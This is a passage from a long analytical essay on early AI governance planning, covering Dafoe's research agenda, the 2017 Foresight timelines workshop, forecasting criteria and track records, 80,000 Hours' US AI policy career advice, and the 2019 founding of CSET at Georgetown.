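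Dafoe explained the reasoning at more length in an interview with Wiblin and Harris, which they recorded earlier and published in May 2018. Wiblin asked which question was most important to deal with quickly. Dafoe agreed that some problems mattered more than others, but said nobody knew well enough which core problems were also precise and self-contained enough to work on. He therefore wanted to match people to problems instead of directing everyone to the same one. "We basically need a social science of the AI revolution," he said. A historian could study the failed attempt to put nuclear energy under international control, an economist could model a race, and a philosopher could work on values.

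By this time Dafoe was more hopeful than Flynn had been about how many people could help. He agreed that disentanglement research had the highest priority and was hard to scale, but he thought the group had already identified enough clear questions for ordinary researchers in several fields to start work. He believed that even people without the most useful backgrounds could retrain within a year. If so, someone who began when the agenda came out would have been ready about when the imaginary laboratory saw its breakthrough coming.

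In the same interview, Dafoe responded to people who thought transformative AI was many decades away. He argued that a society should have "a portfolio of policy investments that focus on different risks", including any large risk it cannot confidently rule out. Sceptics can accept this argument without expecting transformative AI soon, as long as they admit they might be wrong.

The NIPS slides present the same idea as a set of mistakes to avoid. Two are being overconfident that something will happen and being overconfident that it won't. A third is concluding from the uncertainty that there is no use in studying it, to which Dafoe responded, "Uncertainty does not imply futility."

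The argument succeeds as a reply to that sceptic, but it does not establish how large the investment should be. A risk that nobody can rule out might have a probability of 1% or 30%, and a 30% risk presumably deserves much more money. Dafoe's 10% and 25% could have helped to set the amount, but he used them only to show that the problem deserved serious attention.

The argument also leaves open how fast to spend. Dafoe said of the social science of AI that "we don't know how quickly we need it", which Wiblin found a little reassuring, since there might be more time than people thought. The abstract of Dafoe's January 2018 Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), is more urgent, saying that the world needs solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". The two statements are compatible, because an unknown deadline could be near or decades away. Decades would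 leave time for a slower programme of research that would be a waste if the deadline were next year. On the podcast in August, Dafoe gave the speed of AI development as a reason for some scholars and policymakers to look 10, 15 or 20 years ahead.

Wiblin also raised the objection that the whole subject was too speculative, because nobody could know what the world would look like when the answers became relevant. Dafoe conceded that any plan for ten years ahead needed wide margins of error. He said that the group had already glimpsed some policy recommendations, but that these needed much more work before it could share and advocate them. He blamed a lack of time for research, because members were spending so much of it on building the community and speaking at events. Training people and building the field for later were already taking time from policy advice and delaying it.

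### The policy cluster

Version 1.0 has no cluster for policy, but an earlier draft had one. In an endnote to his September 2017 essay, Flynn quoted a draft by Dafoe that divided the field into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. The draft already compared the field to building a city, and the fourth cluster involved developing the actual policies that would get the city built.

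The fourth cluster does not appear in the surviving records of Dafoe's talks from the following months. The NIPS slides, the interview with Wiblin and the Stanford abstract all have three clusters, with "AI governance" as the third. By August 2018 Dafoe had renamed the third cluster "AI ideal governance", and the comparison with a city stopped at the master plan. He still introduced the technical landscape as a foundation for "our later study of AI politics, ideal governance, and policy", a trace of the older scheme, although no section on policy follows.

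Dafoe brings back the policy cluster in the 2019 slides, describing it as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". His example is the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to share any extreme profits. He does not explain the cluster's removal or return in any of these documents.

The omission left a gap that Jade Leung had already noticed when she commented on a draft of Flynn's essay. She asked where policy research fitted between broad strategy and the practical work of getting measures adopted. She meant comparing the available policy mechanisms before anyone started lobbying for one. Version 1.0 of the agenda describes possible international agencies and what a well-governed world might look like, but contains little about which law or agreement should come first. Dafoe saw this difficulty, and wrote that if researchers could design a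 sufficiently attractive model of governance, the problem would reduce to one of "sequencing", or how to move from the present to that future. The agenda does not assign anyone to work on sequencing, which is largely a matter of timing.

The agenda favours an international safety agency and early work on agreements, and it includes the question of what tools a state could use to control AI research. On the podcast, Dafoe explained that governance is a broader term than policy. Policy usually means what companies or governments do intentionally, while governance also includes public opinion, norms and unplanned institutions. He was wary of regulation in particular, because AI moved so quickly that a rule might be out of date by the time it came into force, or be based on an older understanding of the technology. He still considered regulation essential in some cases, for safety and to correct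 market failures.

Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute who took part in the same conversation, objected to the idea that technology was simply running ahead of policy. She argued that people and institutions were already making political and ethical decisions when they chose how to design AI, so policy should be part of that process from the start. Dafoe said he agreed. Her point raises a problem for any plan that leaves policy to a later stage, because developers and governments will set policies in the meantime whether or not the research is ready.

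### Whether breadth suits an unknown date

Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, partly because people often need to anticipate them earlier than opportunities, and partly because markets are less likely to deal with them. Within that focus, he declined to choose between work that prepared for AI to arrive early and work that prepared for it to arrive late.

One argument for breadth is that an agenda for a whole field has to be useful to people whose skills and beliefs its author cannot know in advance. A tax law specialist who read it in 2018 would probably have done better work on taxing AI companies than on preventing a cyber war, even if cyber war mattered more. Breadth also protects a field against shared mistakes. One commenter under Flynn's essay had argued for encouraging people to develop their own perspectives on AI strategy, because a recommendation that several of them reached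 independently would be more likely to be right. A small group that agreed on a single priority in 2018 could not have checked its conclusions this way.

The difficulty is that GovAI had only five full-time researchers, whereas a society has thousands of other people to cover the slower problems. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Let *N* be the researchers available now and *p* the chance that AI arrives early. If it arrives late, other people will have added a further amount of work, *F*. Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt did, that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort, and that work aimed at one case is no help in the other. The best number of people to assign to the early case is then

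$$x = p\,(N+F)$$

up to a maximum of *N*. With five researchers and a 10% chance of early arrival, the results are as follows.

| Later work by others (*F*) | Researchers to assign to the early case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 5 |

If nobody else will ever work on the problem, the group should divide its time in proportion to the probabilities, with half of one person's time going to early arrival. If others will eventually do nine times as much work as the group can do now, all five people should prepare for the early case, even though the late case is nine times as likely. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had guessed that a late-arriving problem would receive about ten times as much total work as an early one, which is close to the case in the last row.

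The model is an exaggeration. Real researchers are not interchangeable, and much of the work would be useful whether advanced AI arrived early or late, including nearly everything the imaginary laboratory needed to know. Early work on slow problems may also attract the people who will later finish it. But the model does show that even if society should spread its effort, it doesn't follow that a small group should spread its own in the same way. A group that wants society's effort to be balanced may have to specialise in whatever everyone else is neglecting, which in 2018 was preparation for an early arrival. Economists were already studying automation and inequality, as Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, but hardly anyone was planning for a laboratory two years away from building advanced AI.

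The agenda's breadth therefore suited it to guiding newcomers but made it much less useful as a plan for Dafoe and his colleagues. Dafoe could have ranked the questions separately for different timelines without committing himself to a date, and his own remarks contain most of what he needed to do so. Someone who expected general AI within ten years could have started with safety testing, races between laboratories, state control of AI research and draft agreements, and left the competition over taxes until later. Someone who expected it in fifty years could have given much more time to inequality, forms of government and the long-term design of institutions.

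According to the preface, Dafoe could recommend priorities to "any given individual", but not to the community as a whole. He gave that advice in person, at conferences and by email, when he was already short of time for research. A page of conditional rankings in the agenda would have reached everyone who downloaded it.

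## Attempts to narrow the uncertainty: the Foresight workshop and the agenda's forecasting plan

Separate priorities for early and late arrival help only people who have some idea which to expect. Most people planning for advanced AI in 2017 and 2018 accepted the uncertainty, but a workshop in San Francisco in August 2017 and a few pages of Dafoe's agenda a year later were attempts to reduce it.

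### The workshop in San Francisco

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on nanotechnology, cybersecurity and AI, held its workshop on 10 August 2017. Some researchers had begun to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, so drafting policies for its arrival seemed more urgent. Duettmann (2017) reported on the discussion that November in *Artificial General Intelligence*.

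The 22 participants included Katja Grace and John Salvatier, from the team behind the 2016 expert survey; researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI; and Brundage, Flynn and two of their Oxford colleagues. Seven weeks later, Flynn published his essay on waiting. The workshop was therefore not much of an independent check on the Oxford group's beliefs.

Participants' estimates ran from 0 to 80 years. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because it came from counting either civilisation as a whole as a superintelligence or some primitive existing system as AGI. Participants gave considerable weight to dates more than 25 years away, but many also gave significant weight to earlier dates, and they did not dismiss arrival within five to ten years.

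Duettmann explains some of the disagreement by which other unsolved problems researchers compared AI to. Solving quantum gravity mostly requires an insight, which could come next year or in fifty years. Building a living cell from scratch is so laborious that it will certainly take many decades. Quantum computers might arrive within several decades through steady improvement of existing methods. Researchers had generally thought AI combined the difficulties of quantum gravity and cell-building, but some now thought it was more like quantum computing.

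The participants doubted that anyone could estimate AI's arrival date well. People tend to underestimate how long projects take, and they may overlook a kind of progress they have never seen. In a small community, several people can hold the same opinion because they all heard one person's guess. Duettmann recommended keeping a broad range of dates rather than insisting on consensus, and giving more weight to people who track how their predictions turn out.

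Duettmann records no decision on whether to discuss dates in public. The closest point is a worry about fatalism. The arrival date depends partly on what researchers and governments do, and people who talk about it as fixed may stop trying to influence it. This is a good reason to state the assumptions behind a date but a weak reason to keep the date secret, and Duettmann published the whole range.

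The participants also disagreed about which date to aim for. Some favoured building AGI early, before more powerful hardware made a sudden leap more likely and before more groups could join a race. Others preferred to develop narrower AI services and postpone AGI until somebody had solved the safety problem, or perhaps for ever. Planners who hope to move the date by decades can't treat it only as something to forecast.

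The workshop had set out to match policies to arrival dates, but Duettmann organised the policies by type of danger instead.

| Danger | When it arises | Some of the ideas discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure computer systems | Already present | The US National Security Agency tells companies privately about flaws in their systems, with a deadline after which it publishes them |
| Narrow AI, including autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses | Very soon | More transparency from large companies; a universal basic income |
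| Competition to build AGI | Soon or much later | Limits on the kinds of AI that anyone may build; a global council; automatic penalties for breaking agreements |

The table shows that the estimates contributed little. AGI is the only danger listed whose date was seriously disputed, and the table gives the same policies for it whether it is 10 or 80 years away. Duettmann argued that safety work should be useful across a wide range of dates, but that extra effort should go to work that matters if AGI comes soon, especially if that work would also help later. Cotton-Barratt had reached much the same position two years earlier without a workshop on dates.

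The general advice to governments was to investigate near-term threats, encourage cooperation and give more money to AI safety organisations. Several of those organisations had staff at the workshop. The institute's next meetings moved away from arrival dates to coordination in 2018 and cooperation in 2019, according to the Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

### Measuring, modelling and asking

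Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had also been working on forecasts. Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) mentions that Ord ran a forecasting exercise on AI timelines that spring. In his doctoral dissertation, Brundage explored scenario planning, in which people work through several contrasting futures without having to decide which is most likely. Dafoe wanted something more systematic, and his agenda sets out three kinds of work.

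Researchers would begin by measuring the computing power, talent, data, insight and money that go into AI. Dafoe wanted figures for each important company and country, especially China, which he thought was potentially pivotal and poorly understood.

They would then model how these inputs turn into progress. The simplest model extends a trend. Dafoe cited an estimate by AI Impacts that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every three to five years. He also cited a finding by Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train leading systems had been doubling every 3.5 months.

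Those trends can't continue together for long. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 million and the computing power a dollar buys doubles in four years. After four years of growth at the faster rate, the largest run would need about 13,000 times as much computing power and cost about $6.7 billion. Dafoe noted that extrapolation works only if the trend lasts and the forecaster knows how the input affects the outcomes that matter.

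A more ambitious model would predict performance from all the inputs at once. Dafoe wanted rival schools of thought to make explicit, comparable predictions from such models so that others could check them. If the models worked, people could use them to forecast, and if they failed, the failure would be "hard evidence of our ignorance".

Expert judgement would have to fill the remaining gaps. Dafoe asked which groups of experts are well calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He also asked how best to combine their answers, and whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the long range.

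### Six criteria for a forecasting target

Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to learn from it, so forecasters need nearer targets. In an appendix to the agenda, Dafoe lists six qualities that a good one should have:

1. It is relevant, because it points to an important economic, military or technical achievement.
2. It is an accurate indicator of that achievement.
3. It is well specified, so that judges will not later have to ask what the question meant.
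4. It is reasonably likely to happen soon. People learn little when an event with a chance below 1% fails to occur, and most when the chance is near 50%.
5. It is "epistemically temporally fractal", meaning that people who forecast it well over short periods should also do well over long ones.
6. It adds information to the other targets, so that the whole set covers different routes to advanced AI without much overlap.

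He defines the accuracy criterion with probabilities. Let *E* mean that some important event has happened or is near, and let *Y* mean that AI has reached the target. A good indicator satisfies

$$P(Y\mid E)\approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{not }Y\mid \text{not }E)\approx 1$$

AI should almost always have reached the target when the event is near, and almost never when it isn't. Dafoe does not define "near", so anyone using the test must choose a period, such as five years.

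### How far one observation moves a planner

A planner can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an indicator should change their mind:

$$P(E\mid Y)=\frac{P(Y\mid E)\,P(E)}{P(Y\mid E)\,P(E)+P(Y\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)}$$

As an example with invented figures, suppose the planner starts with a 10% probability that transformative AI is near. If an indicator is strong, with both of Dafoe's probabilities at 0.95, reaching its target raises the planner's probability to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. The table compares this result with the one for a weak indicator, where both of Dafoe's probabilities are 0.70.

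| Indicator | Chance of seeing the target reached | Probability that AI is near if it is reached | Probability that AI is near if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.95) | 14% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Weak (0.70) | 34% | 21% | 4.5% |

The strong indicator makes an unlikely possibility the most likely one. The weak indicator doubles the planner's probability, but only to about 20%.

When an event is improbable, false alarms make an indicator less informative than missed warnings do. If the indicator reaches its target in 70% of true cases and 5% of the others, reaching it raises the planner's probability to 61%. If it reaches the target in 95% of true cases and 30% of the others, the probability rises only to 26%.

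The same arithmetic shows that two of Dafoe's aims for targets conflict, which he does not discuss. He wanted targets to be accurate indicators, and he thought people would learn most from targets with about a 50% chance of being reached. But a perfect indicator of an event with a 10% chance has only a 10% chance of being reached. If a target has a 50% chance, reaching it can't raise the probability of that event above 20%, however well the target was chosen, so targets that are good for testing forecasters are often poor warnings.

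Several weak indicators can partly make up for this. If AI reaches three independent targets of this kind, the probability rises to 59%. Dafoe's sixth criterion matters because if the same advance produced all three results, the planner has made only one observation and should stay near 21%.

### Winograd schemas as a milestone

Dafoe mentions Winograd schemas as a milestone that AI had not reached in 2018 and an example of the common sense it lacked. A Winograd schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to, such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find these questions easy. A forecaster in 2018 could have chosen as a target a program that answers 90% of a published set correctly.

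The Winograd Schema Challenge would have scored very well on specification, because its questions and answers are fixed and guessing gets half of them right. It was also relevant, because it was meant to test common sense, which many people thought general intelligence depended on. A solution was likely enough to come soon, and language models reached about 90% on the original set in 2019.

The target's weak point was its accuracy as a sign of general AI. A program can answer many of the questions by learning which words tend to go together, without the broad understanding the questions were supposed to test. The models of 2019 still failed at many things a child can do, so anyone who had taken the target to mean that general AI was a year or two away would have been wrong.

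The milestone does better on the fifth criterion than that suggests. The score rose because developers trained larger language models on more text, and this approach drove much of the later progress. A forecaster who had predicted the result for that reason had learned something useful about the next five years. But the same approach raised scores on other language tests, so adding several of those to the set would have contributed little.

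Duettmann had warned of this problem a year earlier. Participants in San Francisco thought milestones should be general, because developers can train a system to pass a narrow test and an early AGI might do badly on it. One suggestion was to measure how much AI shortens the time to the next scientific breakthrough. This measure is closer to what matters but much harder to specify, since judges would have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough and when it would have happened without AI.

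### The forecasting work that followed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, built roughly the kind of model Dafoe had requested. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it, and put a 50% chance on arrival by about 2050. A 2019 survey of AI researchers gave about 2060 for human-level machines. Neither did much to narrow the range of plausible dates. *Forecasting AI progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021) proposed a research agenda for the subject, partly because AI governance needed one, but found that little work had yet been done.

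Later researchers tried to establish what an indicator would mean before AI reached it. METR, which measures AI capabilities, ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR 2025). The pilot asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, how fast AI would advance in several hypothetical cases. This helps with Dafoe's accuracy test because, until transformative AI arrives, nobody can observe how often a warning sign precedes it. Forecasters have to estimate those probabilities by judgement, and METR found that people disagreed considerably about how to interpret the measurements.

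### How accurate the forecasters were

The largest test so far began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates the forecasts to June through October, just before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

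| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the people with the best general record were less accurate. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about technology. But there are only four results, and they probably amount to one large surprise instead of four, because better language models improved all of them.

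Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Extending a trend can also mislead when the pace changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, although perhaps only for tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

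People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks (1.1 against 1.13). According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents' forecasts were too high on one programming test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

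The forecasters were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

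The respondents were unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and some answered after OpenAI had announced a model that did far better on FrontierMath. Still, their errors suggest that a benchmark can be easy to forecast and remain a poor guide to what governments care about. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded AI 2027's forecast, but the company's valuation and the speed-up of AI research were behind.

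In spring 2026, AI nearly reached experts' year-end forecast on one technical measure within three weeks of the survey's opening. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours, which the median expert had expected by 2030, would take fewer than one and a half more doublings.

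None of this has yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet, so Dafoe's fifth criterion could still prove right. But a planner in 2026 could not use forecasters' track records to settle the argument over timelines.

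### Whether better forecasts would have changed the plans

The earlier comparison of waiting and advising gives a rough estimate of how much a better forecast would have helped. With a 10% chance that AI would arrive before the later advice, waiting was justified only if that advice would be worth more than 1.11 times as much as advice now. The threshold rises to 1.26 times if a weak indicator raises the chance to 21%, and to 3.1 times if a strong one raises it to 68%.

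Someone who thinks that more study would double the value of their advice should keep studying at 10% or 21% and stop at 68%. Only the strong indicator could change their mind, and it had a 14% chance of doing so. Nobody in 2018 had an indicator that good, and the experience with Winograd schemas and later benchmarks suggests that one would have been hard to find.

The forecasts also erred by predicting slower progress than occurred, so a planner who relied on superforecasters in 2022 would have felt safe taking a long course of training. For that reason, Duettmann's advice to put extra effort into preparing for early arrival was better than waiting for more precise dates.

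Better forecasts would have improved the content of the advice even less. Flynn held back most recommendations because he didn't know which policies would help, and a funding agency could support safety research whether AI was near or far. A reliable date would have helped his readers choose between a one-year master's degree and a five-year doctorate, but it would not have told them whether to recommend a national AI laboratory.

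## Washington in 2019: founding a policy centre before the advice was settled

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours urged Americans to start careers in AI policy, and Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million to launch a think tank in Washington. Nobody involved had a reliable date for transformative AI or an agreed list of policies to promote. Both organisations were preparing people to give good policy advice once someone had worked out what to recommend.

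### The career guide

Niel Bowerman, a specialist in AI policy careers, wrote 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. It drew on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal science and technology employees, three congressional staffers, and various advisers and researchers. Bowerman expected the US government to play a key role in the development and use of advanced AI. Competing developers might neglect safety, and a government could make that worse or prevent it. A good outcome therefore seemed more likely if more officials understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. He thought there was room for hundreds of people to prepare for such work.

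80,000 Hours revised its 2019 guide, *Working in US AI policy*, in July 2023. The summary changed little, but the revised version dropped "one day" from its description of posts that "may one day allow" people to work on the most relevant policies.

To show that senior officials matter, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget, $1.2 trillion when the guide first appeared, by the number of people at each level. That gives about $100 million a year for each of 12,000 senior civil servants and political appointees. The revised table has $142 million, which fits the larger budget of 2022. 80,000 Hours admits that this method counts the same money several times. It adds that some of the most important actions on AI, such as negotiating an agreement, would cost very little.

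The chance of reaching such a post is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours calculated that a federal employee in Washington would on average spend 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the level just below political appointees. But its own figures give only about 2%, with about 7,000 of these posts and 370,000 federal employees in the city. If people who reach that level spend a third of their careers there, an average of 2% implies about a 6% chance of reaching it. For planning purposes, 80,000 Hours assumed a 10% chance. It wanted at least 20 senior officials who were familiar with advanced AI, which would require 200 people to start on this career path at 10%, or more than 300 at 6%.

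### Whether it was too early, and whether one person matters

Bowerman argued from rapid progress and uncertainty rather than from a forecast. In a passage of the original that Giving Compass reprinted, he wrote that these meant AI's long-term effects "might be decision-relevant soon". The only arrival date in the revised guide is in a footnote comparing AI with climate change, which gives a median estimate of 122 years for the full automation of jobs. That is the latest of the 2016 survey's headline figures, and a reader who mistook it for a forecast of transformative AI would have seen little reason to hurry.

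80,000 Hours does not separately answer the objection that it may be too early, but it does address a related problem. An official has to be in the right job when the important decisions come up, and nobody knows when that will be or which agency will make them. People also tend to rise more slowly in government than in other industries. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming someone others consult wherever they work, or rising through a university or think tank and then seeking a political appointment, which is extremely competitive.

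It argues for starting early because present decisions can limit later ones, and because a policy trap is often impossible to escape by the time everyone can see it. A successor guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, uses the PATRIOT Act to show how little warning there can be. Congress passed the act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That was too little time to train new experts, so Congress had to rely on existing expertise.

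80,000 Hours also suggests readers may want to concentrate on scenarios in which general AI arrives suddenly or unexpectedly, because one person's actions could matter most then. It warns that if very few people are working on a problem, they should not all focus on such scenarios. A sudden arrival would favour people already in government, but their seniority would depend on the date. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in 2019 might be near the top of government if the breakthrough came in 2045, but would have had only three years in a junior job if it came in 2024.

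80,000 Hours largely concedes the objection that one person has little influence. It expects the typical person on this path to have little social impact, and recommends the path because a few might have an enormous one. Most of the mid-level and senior officials it interviewed could describe something important they had done, though it had not checked their stories. They had more often stopped a harmful policy than brought about a remarkably good one. People who enter government before the strategy is clear may therefore still be useful, since they may recognise an obviously bad AI policy even if they can't yet say which one is best.

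### How long each route takes

The revised guide ranks a job at a leading AI company first, partly because people there can spend all their time on AI and move into government later. It also recommends fellowships that place people in Congress or a federal agency, jobs at think tanks or on congressional staff, and a master's or law degree followed by a federal job. It advises against joining the military, because there are too many ranks to climb and the early work has nothing to do with AI.

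80,000 Hours gives no number of years for any of these. The table is based on typical lengths for American degrees and fellowships, and on an assumed twenty years from the start of a degree to a senior post. The third column uses Dafoe's summary of the survey, which gives a 10% chance of arrival within ten years and 25% within twenty. The first 10% is spread evenly over the decade. The fourth column is for someone with short timelines, who thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival within ten years and the same chance each year.

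| Route | Years needed | Chance that AI arrives first, on the survey | Chance that AI arrives first, on short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year fellowship, for someone already qualified | 1 | 1% | 7% |
| Master's degree, then two years in a junior post | 4 | 4% | 24% |
| Law degree, then two years in a junior post | 5 | 5% | 29% |
| Six-year doctorate, then a one-year fellowship | 7 | 7% | 38% |
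| Degree, then a climb to a senior post | 20 | 25% | 75% |

On the survey's figures, uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a weak objection to any of these routes, since even the slowest has a 75% chance of being completed in time. The 10% chance of ever getting a senior post reduces that route's value much more. Together, these figures give a 7.5% chance of holding such a post before AI arrives.

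On short timelines that falls to 2.5%, and the faster routes look much better. A qualified person should apply for a fellowship or a job at a think tank, an AI company or a congressional office. A master's degree still makes sense for someone who needs one to qualify. A doctorate is hard to justify unless the student can do useful policy work during it, especially as the main decisions may come before the AI does. If they come five years before the AI, the chance that a new doctoral student will be too late rises from 38% to more than half.

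Someone halfway to a senior post when AI arrives already has some influence as a mid-level official. People can also train and work at the same time. Helen Toner, one of the new think tank's founding staff, was about to begin a master's degree in security studies while working there as director of strategy.

Ord, citing a later essay by Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, and that people who held them wanted to start preparing because it could take a long time. Most of the routes in the table fit within that period, and only rising to a senior post would take nearly all of it.

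### The founding of CSET

A new institution can avoid most of the delay by hiring people who have already spent years in government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, did this from the start. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. His team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, a former director of cyber policy at the Pentagon, and a judge who had spent fifteen years on the appeals court for the armed forces.

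Other staff came from the circles that had produced the research agendas. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI. Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had wanted to hold back most policy recommendations, moved from GovAI to CSET, whose job was to make them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, announced it on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The $55 million was to last five years and was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then. Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* described the new centre as the biggest of its kind in the country.

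Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* sets out the reasons for founding the centre. The funder expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept advancing quickly. A major funding decision or a new regulation could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted officials to have good advisers when such decisions arose, without trying to settle the advice beforehand.

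Open Philanthropy also worried that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, a concern it shared with *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Superiority is not the same as security, because a country ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident, or stumble into a war because each side fears losing its weapons unless it strikes first. Open Philanthropy thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of this kind, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

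Open Philanthropy, the funder, listed doubts about the grant that resemble Flynn's. The risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so the grant might be "premature" as a way of producing useful advice. By drawing attention to the subject, CSET could also prompt regulation that might be premature or even harmful. Open Philanthropy trusted the centre to communicate carefully. It accepted the remaining risk because it makes some grants as long bets and did not expect a better chance to fill this gap for some time.

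Matheny was a large part of that chance, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. The grant's timing seems to have depended more on his availability and on interest in Washington than on any forecast of AI. That is probably sensible, because a funder can find out whether a respected former official is free to lead a new centre this year, while nobody can forecast well whether transformative AI is ten or eighty years away.

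### What CSET worked on first

CSET planned to concentrate on AI for its first two years. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, the director describes three streams of research:

- scientific and industrial competitiveness, using data on investment, publications and hardware to compare countries' AI capabilities
- talent and knowledge, including how to design trade and workforce policies and protect information from theft
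- the interaction of AI with other technologies such as cyber operations, and how rival countries could avoid accidents and miscalculation

These questions are about AI as it was in 2019 or would soon be. Matheny said people should worry less about the power of current systems than about their brittleness, since someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He thought they were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" than to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

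Toner was more direct in an interview that July, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019). Wiblin asked whether she or her colleagues thought about machines that could learn to reason generally and take on new tasks as people do. "Not something that I consider in my day job," she answered, though she found it interesting to read about at weekends. She said that people in Washington had a healthy scepticism about the idea, and that CSET wanted its work to be useful for near-term decisions.

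So the funder was thinking about advanced AI, but the centre it paid for was not planning for it. These positions are compatible if near-term work earns the trust that advisers will need later. CSET gave a simpler explanation. Matheny said that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply, and Toner said that conversations with officials determined many of the centre's topics.

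Those officials had a fairly short horizon themselves. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* that policy staff thought about the next four or five years but rarely heard a coherent technical account of what would happen in that time. Most would probably not have agreed to a second meeting with a centre that opened by briefing them on 2060.

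CSET allowed for the possibility that AI would become less important. Toner expected it to remain relevant, but if it faded, as she thought blockchain had, the centre could move on. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were possible later subjects. CSET had also considered biotechnology, but thought a centre at Johns Hopkins was already doing excellent work on it. A review after two years is an easy way to handle uncertainty, since it requires no forecast and commits nobody to one subject for a whole career.

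Within six months the centre was giving advice. Toner told a congressional commission on China that AI was a broad set of methods that the United States could not keep within its borders. Researchers shared nearly everything openly, and she thought export controls or limits on immigration would mostly drive the best of them abroad. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any proposal to see if it still made sense. She also showed the commission figures on patent holders, a rough proxy for AI researchers, in which the United States had a net gain of about 190,000 and China had a net loss of about 50,000.

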